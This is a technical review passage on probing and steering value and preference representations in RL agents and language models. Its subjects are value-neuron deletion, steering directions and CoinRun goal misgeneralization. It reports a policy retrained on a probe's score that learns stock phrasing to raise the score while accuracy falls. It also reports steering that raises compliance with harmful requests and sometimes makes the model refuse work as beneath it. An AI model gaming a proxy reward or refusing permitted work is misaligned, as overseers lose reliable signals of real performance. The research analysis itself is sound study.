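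Readouts taken before the model began to answer were modestly accurate, with an average AUC of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks, compared with 0.62 for question length. For the smallest model, question length predicted better than the readouts on both benchmarks. Readouts taken at the end of the answer mostly had AUCs above 0.8.

For the main deletion experiment, they used a model with 7 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematical problems. They set 1% of the coordinates in its feature vector (about 36 of 3,584) to zero in one layer at a time, then tested the model on MATH500, a set of 500 problems on which it normally scores 75.2%.

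| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Next-token probe | Largest weights | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 61.6% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 75.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 71.6% | 65.8% |

In every column, 1% of the coordinates are deleted. The probe in the next-token column has the same design but predicts the next token instead of the reward. Wanda is an existing method for choosing which parts of a network to prune, based on the sizes of both weights and activations.

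Deleting the value neurons in layer 2 also cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 93.0% to 52.8%, and on ARC, a set of science questions, from 82.2% to 66.2%. Accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed little, rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on the other.

These coordinates clearly matter to the model. Whether they matter because they contain a value estimate is much less certain.

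### Value or sheer size?

Xu and colleagues warn that their value neurons may overlap with coordinates that have unusually large activations. Language networks tend to have a few coordinates whose values are far larger than the rest on almost every input, and later layers can depend on these large values. Setting such a coordinate to zero might therefore break the computation, regardless of what information it carried.

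The random control can't rule this out. If five of the 3,584 coordinates were of this kind, a random 1% would include any of them only about 5% of the time. The other controls give mixed evidence. In layer 2, the team deleted four groups of components that earlier research had identified as unusual. Deleting the coordinates with "massive activations" left accuracy on MATH500 at 76.0%. The largest fall was to 65.8%, from deleting "rogue dimensions" that dominate comparisons between feature vectors, still far above the 37.0% for the value neurons. But the value neurons had their smallest effect in layer 2, and the team did not repeat these controls in other layers. In layer 3, Wanda, which takes activation size into account, cut accuracy by 27 points.

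The next-token probe provides the best evidence against the size explanation. If this way of selecting coordinates favoured large ones, both probes should have picked them, but their choices overlapped by only 0.7%, close to the 0.5% expected by chance. However, deleting the next-token coordinates did not harm the model, even though it works by predicting the next token. Either that information exists in many copies, or ranking coordinates by probe weights doesn't find the ones the model relies on, in which case this control is little better than another random set.

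Similar coordinates also appeared across datasets and in related models. At the 1% level, the overlap between the original model and the version trained by reinforcement learning was 0.283 (shared coordinates divided by all coordinates in either set). About 16 of the 36 coordinates were the same, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that value-related features exist before reinforcement learning. Coordinates with large activations would probably also persist across datasets and training stages, so the overlap fits both explanations.

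Two further controls would help. One would delete coordinates that match the value neurons in typical size and variability but have small readout weights. The other would set each value neuron to its average instead of zero. A readout can only use how a coordinate varies between situations, so fixing it at its average removes its information about value but keeps the usual level that later layers may need. If accuracy stayed high after that change, the collapse must have come from removing that level.

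Xu and colleagues describe their evidence inconsistently. When discussing the experiments, they call them preliminary and not conclusive about causes, and question whether a new set of answers would yield the same neurons. Yet they conclude that the interventions "confirm that value neurons are specifically tied to reward signals". They also thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication but do not give its results.

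### Losing an ability and losing an estimate

Even if size isn't the explanation, a fall in accuracy wouldn't show that the model's choices follow a value estimate. State value doesn't rank the possible next words, so a model without that estimate should still be able to multiply, though it might persist with a hopeless approach, skip a necessary check or give up too soon. The fall from 75.2% to 1.2% looks more like the loss of something that nearly every step requires, and the paper reports no check on whether the model was still writing intelligible solutions.

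It is also unclear why losing a value estimate should spare factual recall. A factual answer is also right or wrong, and the model's chance of success varies from question to question, as it does in mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues found that factual questions were the ones where a model's own features predicted its correctness better than another model's did. The experiment shows an effect specific to reasoning, or perhaps just to long answers. If a deletion adds a 0.2% chance at each token of an error that ruins the answer, a 500-token solution has a 37% chance of avoiding such errors, compared with 98% for a 10-token answer.

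*Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, 2026) used a control that would help here. It compared a deletion in a small group of neurons with a control deletion matched on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The first deletion did more damage to grammar, and the control did more damage to other abilities. General damage can't explain that pattern, because the two deletions were equally harmful overall. An equivalent control for value neurons would lower MATH500 accuracy as much as deleting those neurons does, but have less effect on some behaviour that should depend on expected success, such as abandoning a failing line of reasoning.

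Xu and colleagues also didn't measure how much of the information about success their deletion removed. They showed that 1% of the coordinates is enough to predict success, but the other 99% may be enough too. Fitting a new probe to the remaining coordinates would settle this. If it still predicted success well, the model would have lost most of its mathematical ability while keeping the information about its chances of success, which would be strong evidence against the value interpretation.

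The team's evidence that the value neurons belong to a wider reward system is weaker. They fitted a second readout to changes in the estimated chance of success from one paragraph to the next, and named its most important coordinates "dopamine neurons". When they deleted the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers of a larger model, the peaks and troughs of one dopamine neuron moved, while deleting 20% at random had little effect. But any deletion that seriously disrupts the model's reasoning could also move them.

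The second readout worked better as a selector outside the policy. At each paragraph the model proposed four continuations, and the readout picked one. Average accuracy on MATH500 over three models was 72.3%, against 66.1% for random picks and 67.3% when the model judged its own candidates. Unlike the robot selector of Zhang and colleagues, this one had no simulator to reveal which candidates would succeed, so the gain is better evidence that an outside program can use the information.

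A stronger test of whether the model uses the estimate would replace it instead of deleting it. An experimenter could copy the value neurons' activations from an attempt that is going well into an attempt at the same problem that is going badly. If the model's choices depend on the estimate, it should become less likely to start again or check its work, while its arithmetic stays just as good. Copying the same number of other coordinates, matched for size, should not make it less likely to do either. Xu and colleagues suggest steering these coordinates as a next step, much as Gilg and colleagues did with the preference vector they found.

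## Steering a policy along the direction a readout finds

The obvious way to steer with a linear readout is to add a multiple of its weights w to the features, because this raises the readout's score more than any other change of the same size. But it may barely affect the policy, even if the policy uses the information that the readout detects.

### Reading directions and steering directions

Suppose a robot's network has two features,

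h₁ = s + n and h₂ = n

where s is the network's estimate of success and n is something unrelated, such as the brightness of the image. Subtracting h₂ from h₁ gives s exactly, so the perfect readout has weights (1, −1). Feature h₂ carries no information about s. It gets a weight only because it cancels the noise in h₁.

Steering along w adds 1 to h₁ and subtracts 1 from h₂, which raises the readout by 2. The features change as they would if the estimate rose by 2 and brightness fell by 1. A rise of 2 in the estimate alone would add 2 to h₁ and leave h₂ unchanged.

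The robot's behavior then depends on how its later layers combine the two features. Suppose it persists with a grasp for longer when h₁ + h₂ is higher. That sum equals s + 2n, so a higher estimate makes the robot persist longer, but adding (1, −1) leaves the sum unchanged. An experimenter who steered along w would see no effect and might wrongly conclude that the robot ignores its estimate. If the robot instead persisted for longer when h₁ − h₂ was higher, steering along w would increase persistence more than any other push of the same size.

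Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) described the general relation in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A readout's weights are a filter, which extracts a signal from the features. The activation pattern shows how the features themselves change with the signal:

a = Σ_h w / Var(w·h)

Here Σ_h is the covariance matrix of the features, which records how they vary together. In the example, if s and n are uncorrelated, Σ_h w is (Var(s), 0) and Var(w·h) is Var(s), so the pattern is (1, 0) and h₂ drops out. Neuroscientists use this conversion because a decoder can give weight to brain areas with no relevant signal to cancel noise, as *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains.

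Steering along the pattern imitates the change that usually accompanies a higher score. This is more likely to affect behaviour but less specific, because the pattern includes everything that tends to change with the score. In the toy network described earlier, the pattern for a readout of the ignored feature v would also contain u, the feature the policy uses, whenever the two are correlated.

### Where steering works best

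Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They started from the mean difference Δμ, which is the average feature vector for positive examples (such as true answers) minus the average for negative ones. They then computed

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Σ_W measures how much examples of the same class vary and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, w_λ is simply the mean difference. A smaller λ shifts weight towards directions in which examples of the same class vary little, which usually improves the readout. With λ = 0 and enough data, the result is a filter whose activation pattern is exactly the mean difference. Ridge regression on yes-or-no labels also gives a direction of this form, and a heavier penalty on large weights corresponds to a larger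 λ.

Sadeghi and Becker measured how much steering along each direction changed the model's next-word probabilities on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. They then compared the directions' effects at the same level of change, so that no direction would look better just because it disturbed the model more.

The best readouts, with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, had λ near τ, the average variance per feature within a class. Steering worked best at 10 to 316 times that λ, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. In Gemma, the mean difference was a poor readout of truthfulness (AUC 0.60), but steering along it raised the model's preference for true answers more than steering along the best readout did.

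The size of the gap depended on the setup. The researchers first fitted the directions on texts that differed from the steering prompts, so they repeated the experiment with matched texts. The table shows the steering effect of the direction at λ = τ as a percentage of the mean difference's effect.

| Concept | Texts | LLaMA | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Different | 21% | 25% | 64% |
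| Truthfulness | Matched | 29% | 19% | 130% |
| Sentiment | Different | 76% | 79% | 100% |
| Sentiment | Matched | 22% | 34% | 54% |

The 130% mostly reflects a weaker effect from the mean difference, which fell by two thirds in Gemma when the researchers removed an instruction from the prompt. Even without that instruction, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best readouts were.

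Sadeghi and Becker then tested ten layers in each model. Directions nearer the mean difference steered better in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was an early layer of LLaMA where the mean difference didn't steer truthfulness at all. In four of the 59, the best range for reading overlapped with the best range for steering. The 60 results come from only three models and two concepts, so they are far from independent. Still, the pattern is consistent enough that a failure to steer along a readout's weights is weak evidence that a policy ignores the information. The experimenter should at least try the mean difference too.

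### Steering towards "I don't know"

Sadeghi and Becker also ran an experiment close to the test of state value proposed earlier, in which an experimenter manipulates an estimate of success and predicts that the policy will give up more often. They asked each model 4,000 factual questions, allowing "I don't know" as an answer, and collected six answers per question. They labelled each question by whether at least one of the six answers was correct. They then steered towards the average features of the questions the model had answered incorrectly or declined to answer all six times.

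Steering made the models answer "I don't know" more often, mainly where they had been unsure. The researchers called a wrong answer uncertain if at most two of five additional answers repeated it, and confident if at least four did. Steering turned a further 44%, 30% and 18% of uncertain errors into "I don't know" in LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma, but only 5%, 4% and 2% of confident errors. The models also lost between 1% and 7% of their correct answers. Steering along random directions with the same side effect converted 7%, 9% and 1% of the uncertain errors.

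We would expect this if the models abstain when an internal estimate of success is low. But the models had already abstained on most questions, and abstentions made up 68 to 92% of the examples with no correct answer. The direction therefore mostly separates questions the model declines from questions it answers correctly, and pushing along it might just make the words "I don't know" more likely. Fitting the direction with only wrong answers as the negative examples would distinguish between these explanations, but the researchers did not do this.

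### The preference vector

Gilg and colleagues provide the clearest example of a readout's direction controlling a policy's choices. They call the weights of their preference readout the preference vector. For Gemma-3-27B, the readout's predictions for held-out tasks had a correlation of 0.87 with the utilities fitted to the model's choices, and 0.83 when they held out a whole topic at a time. For the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.87.

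To check whether the readout was only detecting each task's topic, the researchers fitted the same kind of probe to a separate text encoder. This probe predicted less accurately, especially on held-out topics. But the gap might only mean that Gemma represents topics better than the encoder, so they also changed Gemma's preferences while keeping the tasks the same.

One test used an "evil" persona, a prompt telling the model that it enjoys cruelty. The researchers matched each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. They wrote compliant replies into the conversations and applied the readout at the end of each reply. With no persona, the readout scored harmless exchanges 4.52 points higher on average than harmful ones. Under the evil persona, it scored the harmful ones 1.15 points higher. The text encoder's probe, applied to the same conversations, still scored the harmless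 ones higher, although the gap shrank from 3.23 to 1.01. A different persona, which described itself as a conscious AI, narrowed the gap in Gemma's readout but did not reverse it.

Smaller changes had similar effects. In one test, the researchers gave the model a ten-sentence biography and changed only the sentence about its interests. In 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma, the task matching the edited sentence had the largest change in score out of 50 tasks. When they added instructions such as "You adore cheese", changes in the readout correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices on the relevant tasks.

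A fixed description of the task can't explain these shifts, but a feature that tracks whether a task fits the prompt's description of the model's tastes might. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't hold every descriptive feature of the context fixed.

### Moving choices from 1% to 99%

For the causal test, Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma two tasks, added the preference vector to the features of every word in one task, and subtracted it from those in the other. They measured the size of this change as a fraction of the features' average length, and tested 150 pairs of tasks, each in both orders.

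Gemma chose a task about 1% of the time when the vector was subtracted from that task at a strength of 0.06 and added to the other task, and about 99% of the time when the signs were reversed. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The result was similar when one task was harmful and the other harmless.

Steering only one of the two tasks had about half the effect. When both tasks were harmless, lowering one task's score made the model avoid that task, but raising the score made the model only slightly more likely to choose it. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model already values most harmless tasks highly, leaving less room for an increase.

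Under the evil persona, the model chose the harmless task when the researchers added the vector to that task. This counts against the alternative explanation that the vector makes the model follow its instructions more closely, because steering should then always favour the harmful task. The effect also persisted when they moved the persona prompt to an earlier turn.

The vector affects more than choices between tasks. Adding it throughout a prompt raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and subtracting it made the model refuse some harmless ones. At the positive end of the steering range, the model also sometimes turned down work as beneath it. These results fit a vector that represents general approval or willingness about as well as one that represents a precise utility for each task.

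### How far the preference result goes

Because the utilities come from the model's own choices, the steering result doesn't carry over to outcome readouts, whose targets may have no influence on choices.

A readout fitted to choices might detect the decision itself rather than a reason for it. That is less likely here because Gilg and colleagues fitted the probe to prompts containing a single task, where the model had no choice to make, and because steering worked when applied to the words describing the tasks, before the model reached the end of the prompt.

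They also looked for where Gemma stores its decision. They showed the model the same two tasks in both orders and copied the features of the marker that ends the user's turn from one version into the other. Copying them at every layer reversed 57% of choices. Copying them at a single layer reversed more than half of choices for layers 28 to 34, and almost none from layer 35 onwards. Steering the task descriptions worked best in layers 17 to 26, which fits the model evaluating the tasks first and then storing a choice.

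The copied features still reversed 31% of choices when both tasks were replaced with unrelated ones, compared with 84% when the tasks stayed the same. The features apparently encode which slot to choose as well as which task the model prefers.

The readout was most accurate at layer 32, but steering worked best at layer 23. Preferences remained easy to read in later layers, even though steering there had little effect. Choosing a layer by the readout's accuracy would therefore have hidden much of steering's effect.

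Deleting the preference vector's direction had almost no effect. The model made the same choice in 98 to 99% of pairs, even when the deletion was at layer 23. Deleting random directions had a larger effect, leaving only 75 to 96% of choices unchanged. That is odd, since one random direction out of 5,376 should rarely matter. This may be because random directions overlap slightly with the few unusually large coordinates found in many language models, while the fitted direction does not.

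Gilg and colleagues think Gemma computes its choice from many directions and can do so without this one. Several directions did predict utilities on familiar topics, although only the original one generalised to new topics. The deletion and steering results are compatible, because adding the vector can change a choice even when the model has other information to use. But together they show only that Gemma responds to the vector, not how much it relies on that direction in ordinary choices.

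Steering has worked in only one of the two main models, Gemma. In Qwen, the readout's correlation with utilities was 0.95 at the layer where it predicted best, but steering moved the probability of choosing a task by only about 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Pushes up to 40 times stronger at that layer did little more. The Qwen test was a small pilot with ten pairs of tasks and six layers, at depths of 25%, 50%, 58%, 69%, 79% and 90%. Steering in Gemma worked best at about 27 to 42% of the network's depth, and none of the layers tested in Qwen fell in that range. Qwen's design, which sends each word through only some parts of the network, may also make steering harder. Qwen may still have a usable preference direction, but the result shows that accurate reading at a layer doesn't guarantee effective steering there.

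Some of the Gemma analysis was also exploratory. Gilg and colleagues chose the strength of 0.06 after looking at the results, and 38 of the 150 pairs contained a task they had used when choosing the layer. Those choices are unlikely to explain an effect that covers almost the whole possible range, but they may have somewhat inflated its size.

### An accurate correctness probe that did not steer

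In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) tried to steer a language model along the direction of an outcome readout. The model had 0.5 billion parameters and played Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines a few numbers to reach a target. After the model was trained by reinforcement learning from correct answers, a linear probe at the end of its reasoning predicted with an AUC of 0.98 whether its next answer would be correct. Using the probe to pick the best of 16 attempts raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

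They then looked for signs that the model contained information its answers didn't show. Many attempts included several answers, and in 490 of them the model gave a correct answer first and a wrong one last. They reasoned that if the model still internally represented its first answer as correct, the probe's score should stay high. Instead, the score fell from 0.86 before the first answer to 0.15 before the last, close to the 0.09 for attempts where both answers were wrong. When the model moved from a wrong answer to a correct one, the score rose from 0.16 to 0.58.

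This shows that the readout follows the answer the model is about to give. The features could still have contained the fact that the first answer was right, because the researchers trained the probe to predict only whether the next answer would be correct, and it would have learned to ignore anything else. A better test would train a probe on features from before the last answer to predict whether the first was correct. The repeated answers were partly an accident, which the researchers traced to a mismatch in how their evaluation software marked the end of a text.

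The steering test added the probe's direction to the features at the end of the reasoning, then let the model continue. It used 97 partly completed attempts and compared the results with those from adding a random direction. The test was later repeated on a model trained to maximise the probe's score. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. At a strength of 1, the added vector has the same length as the average feature vector.

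| Strength | Original model, probe direction | Original model, random direction | Retrained model, probe direction | Retrained model, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.7% | – | 23.7% | – |
| 0.5 | 56.7% | 63.9% | 25.3% | 21.1% |
| 1 | 59.8% | 57.7% | 25.3% | 17.0% |
| 2 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 17.5% | 22.7% |

In the original model, the probe direction did no better than the random one. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that the probe was "causally inert" before retraining and that retraining made its direction partly causal, citing the 8.3-point advantage at a strength of 1.

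### What 97 attempts can show

The samples are too small for either conclusion. With 97 attempts and an accuracy of about 58%, each percentage has a standard error of about 5 points, and the difference between two independent percentages has one of about 7. The 2-point difference at a strength of 1 in the original model therefore has a 95% interval from roughly −12 to +16 points. If steering had improved accuracy by 8 points, a test of this size would have detected it only about one time in five. Comparing the same attempts under both directions could narrow the interval, but the study doesn't report the paired results.

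For the retrained model, the same calculation gives an interval of −3 to +20 points for the 8.3-point difference, with a p-value of about 0.15. Some of the percentages don't match any whole number of successes out of 97, so this test may have used two attempts per problem. Even if all of those attempts were independent, the p-value would be about 0.04, and this difference is the largest of three.

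The random controls are also unstable. In another run on the retrained model, a random direction at the same strength gave 25.8% accuracy instead of 17.0%, a difference of 8.8 points, which is larger than the claimed effect. The probe direction improved accuracy by only 1.6 points over no steering, so most of its advantage over the random control came from that control's unusually low accuracy.

Yeung and Ramaswamy compare the later effect with a "null band" of −7 to +2 points, but that band is just the range of three differences in the first test and doesn't measure how much results would vary by chance.

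Accuracy is also a poor outcome to measure, as it was for the value neurons. If the model used an estimate of its own success, raising that estimate should make it more likely to commit to an answer without improving its arithmetic. By the end of its reasoning, the model may already have settled on an answer, so a better experiment would steer earlier and count how often it checks its work or starts again.

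### Training a policy on its own readout

The retraining itself produced a much larger change. Yeung and Ramaswamy replaced the reward for correct answers with the probe's score and continued reinforcement learning for 100 steps. In the run that started from the original model, the average probe score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while the correctness reward, which no longer affected the updates, fell from 0.57 to 0.32. A run from an earlier checkpoint also ended with a probe score of 0.99 and worse answers.

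The model had learned to produce the style that the probe associated with correct answers. The researchers counted seven kinds of stock wording, including "step by step" and "therefore". In the original model, 15% of attempts contained at least three kinds, and attempts with more kinds were more often correct. After the run from the earlier checkpoint, every attempt contained at least three kinds, and the number of kinds no longer had much relation to correctness.

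The probe reached an AUC of 0.98 on the original model's answers, but part of that probably came from style. Training the model to raise the probe's score broke the link between the score and correctness. When the researchers instead multiplied the score by the ordinary reward, wrong answers could earn at most a tenth of the maximum, and accuracy did not collapse.

None of this shows that the original model used the probe's direction to choose its answers, because reinforcement learning can find any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour that does not rely on what the model used before.

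### Tracing a probe through a maze agent

Another approach is to examine the network's weights instead of steering its features. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) did this in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* for an agent that moves a mouse through a maze to find cheese. They replaced some of the network's usual operations with products of two linear filters, so they could calculate exactly which input patterns contribute to a chosen output direction. The modified agents learned about as well as ordinary ones.

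Probes trained to detect cheese at one particular position, using 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 without any, had F1 scores of over 99% in most of the main layers, including the first. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of actual cases the probe finds.) These high scores are expected because the cheese is visible in the image. The score fell to 81% at the layer that outputs the actions and to 3% at the agent's value output. The value output is a single number for expected reward, so it is hard to tell from it whether there is cheese at that position.

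Oozeer and colleagues then split a probe's weights into components and traced the strongest one back through the preceding layer. It accounted for 30% of the variation in the weights, and it took 16 components to cover 90%. The filters that contributed most to the strongest component responded to the cheese and partly cancelled responses to other parts of the maze. This explains how the network produces the feature the probe detects.

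The team describes the results as evidence that the probes are causally relevant, but the decomposition covers only the steps leading up to the probe, so the policy might still ignore the feature. The team also removed filters and counted how many steps the agent took to solve 20 mazes. Keeping two filters per output channel in the last convolutional layer was enough for full performance, and removing the whole layer slowed the agent down but didn't stop it from finding the cheese. They chose those filters for their contribution to the layer's output channels, not to the probe. No experiment removed the probe's direction or pushed the agent along it. A direct test would make the features indicate cheese in an empty corner and check whether the agent goes there.

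### Waking a dormant pathway

Even if the mouse did go there, the agent might not normally use the direction the readout found. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) raises this problem for a form of activation patching that replaces only the part of the features lying along a chosen direction. This patching can produce exactly the predicted behaviour through a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs.

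A network with three features is enough to show how. For an input x, let

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, and output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x, and information about x reaches it only through h₃. The output does not depend on h₁, and h₂ is dormant because it is always 0, although changing h₂ would change the output.

An input of −1 has features (−1, 0, −1). Suppose we patch in the features for an input of +1 along the direction (1, 1, 0). The two feature vectors differ by (2, 0, 2), and the component of that difference along (1, 1, 0) is (1, 1, 0). The patched features are therefore (0, 1, −1), and the output is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1. This matches the output for an input of +1, as if the network stored x along that direction. But the patch changed the output by activating h₂, which is normally constant, and left h₃ unchanged. It activated h₂ because the direction also includes h₁, which varies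 with the input but has no effect on the output.

Patching h₁ or h₂ separately would leave the output unchanged. One possible check, then, is to remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore and see whether the effect survives. Makelov and colleagues reported such cases in language models, both in completing sentences with the right name and in factual recall. They also presented a case where patching a direction agreed with what earlier work had established about the network, and they didn't reject the method altogether.

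Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed this diagnosis in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most researchers would accept, and that the examples from language models resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The first objection has some merit, because an explanation can include features that don't affect the next step without being wrong. Some layers in the smallest version of GPT-2 compress 3,072 features into 768, so most of a typical direction has no effect on the next step. Still, the three-feature example proves that changing the output as predicted isn't enough to show how the network normally computes it.

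Value readouts are partly protected from this problem. Makelov and colleagues were mainly concerned with directions that researchers find by searching for an effect on behaviour, and such a search can turn up a dormant feature. A ridge readout fitted to ordinary data gives no weight to a feature that never varies. In the three-feature network, it would split its weight between h₁ and h₃, and steering along the readout's direction would affect behaviour through h₃, which the network uses.

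With a small regularization penalty, a readout can give large weights to features that vary only slightly, and steering along its direction then pushes those features far outside their usual range. Steering along the mean difference carries less of this risk because it changes each feature in proportion to how much that feature differs between the two groups.

The preference vector's very large effect on Gemma could therefore still exaggerate its ordinary role. One could check this by taking two tasks that the model values differently and changing one's score to match the other's, while staying within the range found in ordinary prompts. If Gemma's choices then changed about as much as the difference in utilities predicts, the vector would probably be part of how the model normally chooses. If only much larger changes had an effect, that effect would more likely come from a dormant pathway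 or general disruption.

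## When the value estimate and the policy disagree

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still competently reached the end of the level, usually going past the coin. The team used PPO, which trains a critic alongside the policy, so they could compare the critic's value estimates with the policy's behavior.

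### The coin and the wall

The team ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The average value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When they mapped which pixels affected the estimate most, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, though the coin may still have had some influence.

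Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. In training, the episode ended when the agent reached the coin, so no agent had gone further. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and passed through. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. They conclude that the policy had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, although the reward was for the coin.

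They argue that a policy consistent with its critic would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it. That would follow if the policy used the critic's estimates to choose each move. But this critic, like the simulated walker's, affected the policy only through training, where moving right near the wall always led to the coin. The policy and the critic both fitted the training levels but generalized differently to the new situation.

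### How far a critic resembles a readout

According to the paper's appendix, the actor and critic are separate small networks on top of a shared convolutional network. The critic therefore predicts reward from the same features that the policy uses, much as a readout does. But it is more closely tied to the policy than a readout is, because its errors helped shape those features, it learned from the policy's own episodes, and its estimates determined which actions training reinforced. If even the critic's estimates can disagree with the policy, we shouldn't assume that a readout fitted after training will agree with it.

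The comparison is less informative about what a readout could find. A critic learns only from situations the policy reaches, while a researcher can fit a readout to levels with the coin in unusual places. If the shared features still record the coin's position, that readout might predict reward well where the critic failed. A critic's estimates may also lag behind the policy as it changes. The comparison is weaker still for language models, whose critics are often separate networks that share no features with the finished policy.

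### Four explanations

A readout may give a high value to a situation where the policy then fails, or score one action highest while the policy takes another. The table gives four possible explanations and a way to test each.

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The readout fails off-distribution | Run the policy many times from the same situation and average the rewards | Predictions match the averages in familiar situations but not in new ones |
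| The readout estimates a different quantity, horizon or policy | Measure returns in other ways, for example with the policy that produced the fitting data in control | Predictions match one of these other returns better |
| The policy ignores information it has | Freeze the features and retrain only the output layer | The policy now succeeds in cases where it used to fail |
| The policy pursues something else | Move the suspected alternative target away from the intended one | The policy follows the alternative |

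The last two are the hardest to tell apart, because a policy that pursues something else will also leave some information unused. The direction of the policy's mistakes helps distinguish them. The mistakes should be predictable from the other target's position if the policy is pursuing one, and scattered if it is merely overlooking information.

In CoinRun, the critic clearly fails off-distribution. When an agent reaches the end of a level with no coin there and doesn't turn back, it will earn nothing, yet the critic's estimate is about as high as when the coin is present. The team didn't measure returns from those images, but given the reward rule, the estimate is almost certainly wrong. A different horizon probably doesn't explain the error, because the critic learned from the policy's own rewards with a discount factor of 0.999, which reduces a reward 100 steps away by only about 10%.

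The permeable wall tests for another target by separating "reach the wall" from "move right". The policy moved right every time. So two of the explanations are correct, one for the critic and one for the policy.

The team didn't probe the shared features for the coin's position, so we don't know whether the policy also fails to use information in those features. The agents missed the coin slightly less often than they would have if it had been invisible, so it had some effect on their moves. Agents trained with randomly placed coins in just 2% of levels were much better at reaching the coin in new places, but that training changed the whole network. Retraining only the policy's output layers on such levels would show whether the original features were already sufficient, as they were for the chess network Maia-2.

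"Pursues" may also be too strong a word for moving right, which could be a habit. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test that compares a path's probability under two assumptions. The first is that the agent is heading for some goal, with the probability averaged over possible goals. The second is that the agent follows a fixed rule linking what is in front of it to a move. In a simple grid, a path to the goal's old position was about 8 million times as probable under the first assumption, while a path with random wandering was more than ten times as probable under the second. But the researchers scripted these paths, and they didn't apply the test to CoinRun.

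### Critics that can't rank the next step

When a language model is solving a problem, the true state value is its chance of finishing with a correct answer. Researchers can measure this by having the model continue the same text many times. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) used 256 continuations per reasoning step for a 7-billion-parameter model solving competition mathematics. They compared the results with the estimates of PPO's critic, a separate network.

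The critic did well on the usual measure, with an explained variance (like R², but ignoring any constant error) between 0.7 and 0.9 across the team's tasks. But when the team sampled five next steps from the same point, the critic picked the best one at close to the chance rate for most of training and improved only slightly.

A critic can achieve both results by estimating only how hard a problem is, the same shortcut that inflated the scores of failure predictors. Suppose the model solves half of the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that outputs only 0.95 or 0.05 to match leaves 0.0475 of the 0.25 variance in outcomes unexplained, so its explained variance is 0.81, even though it gives all five next steps the same score.

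The ranking test is also hard in itself. Most steps hardly change the chance of success, and with 256 continuations each measured value has a standard error of up to 3 percentage points, so a step sometimes ranks first only by luck. Still, averaging a few new continuations (nine by default) identified the top-ranked step far more reliably than the critic did.

The policy improved anyway, and the mathematics of PPO explains why it could. In a common setting, the estimated advantage of a token is R − V̂(s), the final reward minus the critic's estimate for the text before that token. The critic's average contribution to the policy's update is then proportional to

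V̂(s) Σ_a π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = V̂(s) ∇Σ_a π(a|s) = 0

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's weights. The sum of the probabilities is always 1, so its gradient is zero. The rewards teach the policy which tokens help, and the critic only reduces the noise. A policy can therefore learn to prefer better steps from a critic that can't tell them apart. Better estimates do speed this up. When Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with sampled continuations, the policy reached PPO's best accuracy up to three times faster and then surpassed it.

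Critics still have this weakness. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a PPO critic's estimate rises and falls with the true chance of success. The two moved in the same direction 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end. In one solution, the false claim that x = 0 was the only answer cut the chance of success by 99 percentage points, while the critic's estimate rose by almost 4.

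They also kept the policy fixed and trained new critics on its outcomes, which is close to fitting a value readout. Standard critics got the direction right 50.5 to 50.7% of the time, so a changing policy isn't the main problem. A redesigned critic reached 52.7%. Its design comes from Bayes' rule, which gives

logit V(s_{t+1}) − logit V(s_t) = log [Pr(a_t | s_t, success) / Pr(a_t | s_t, failure)]

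where logit V = log[V/(1 − V)]. If a token is twice as common in continuations that succeed as in those that fail, choosing it doubles the odds of success, for example from 50% to 67%. The new critic therefore adds up one contribution per token instead of estimating each value from scratch. Policies trained with it scored 7.0 and 8.4 points higher than with ordinary PPO on two models, a large gain for a critic that still gets the direction right only slightly more often than chance.

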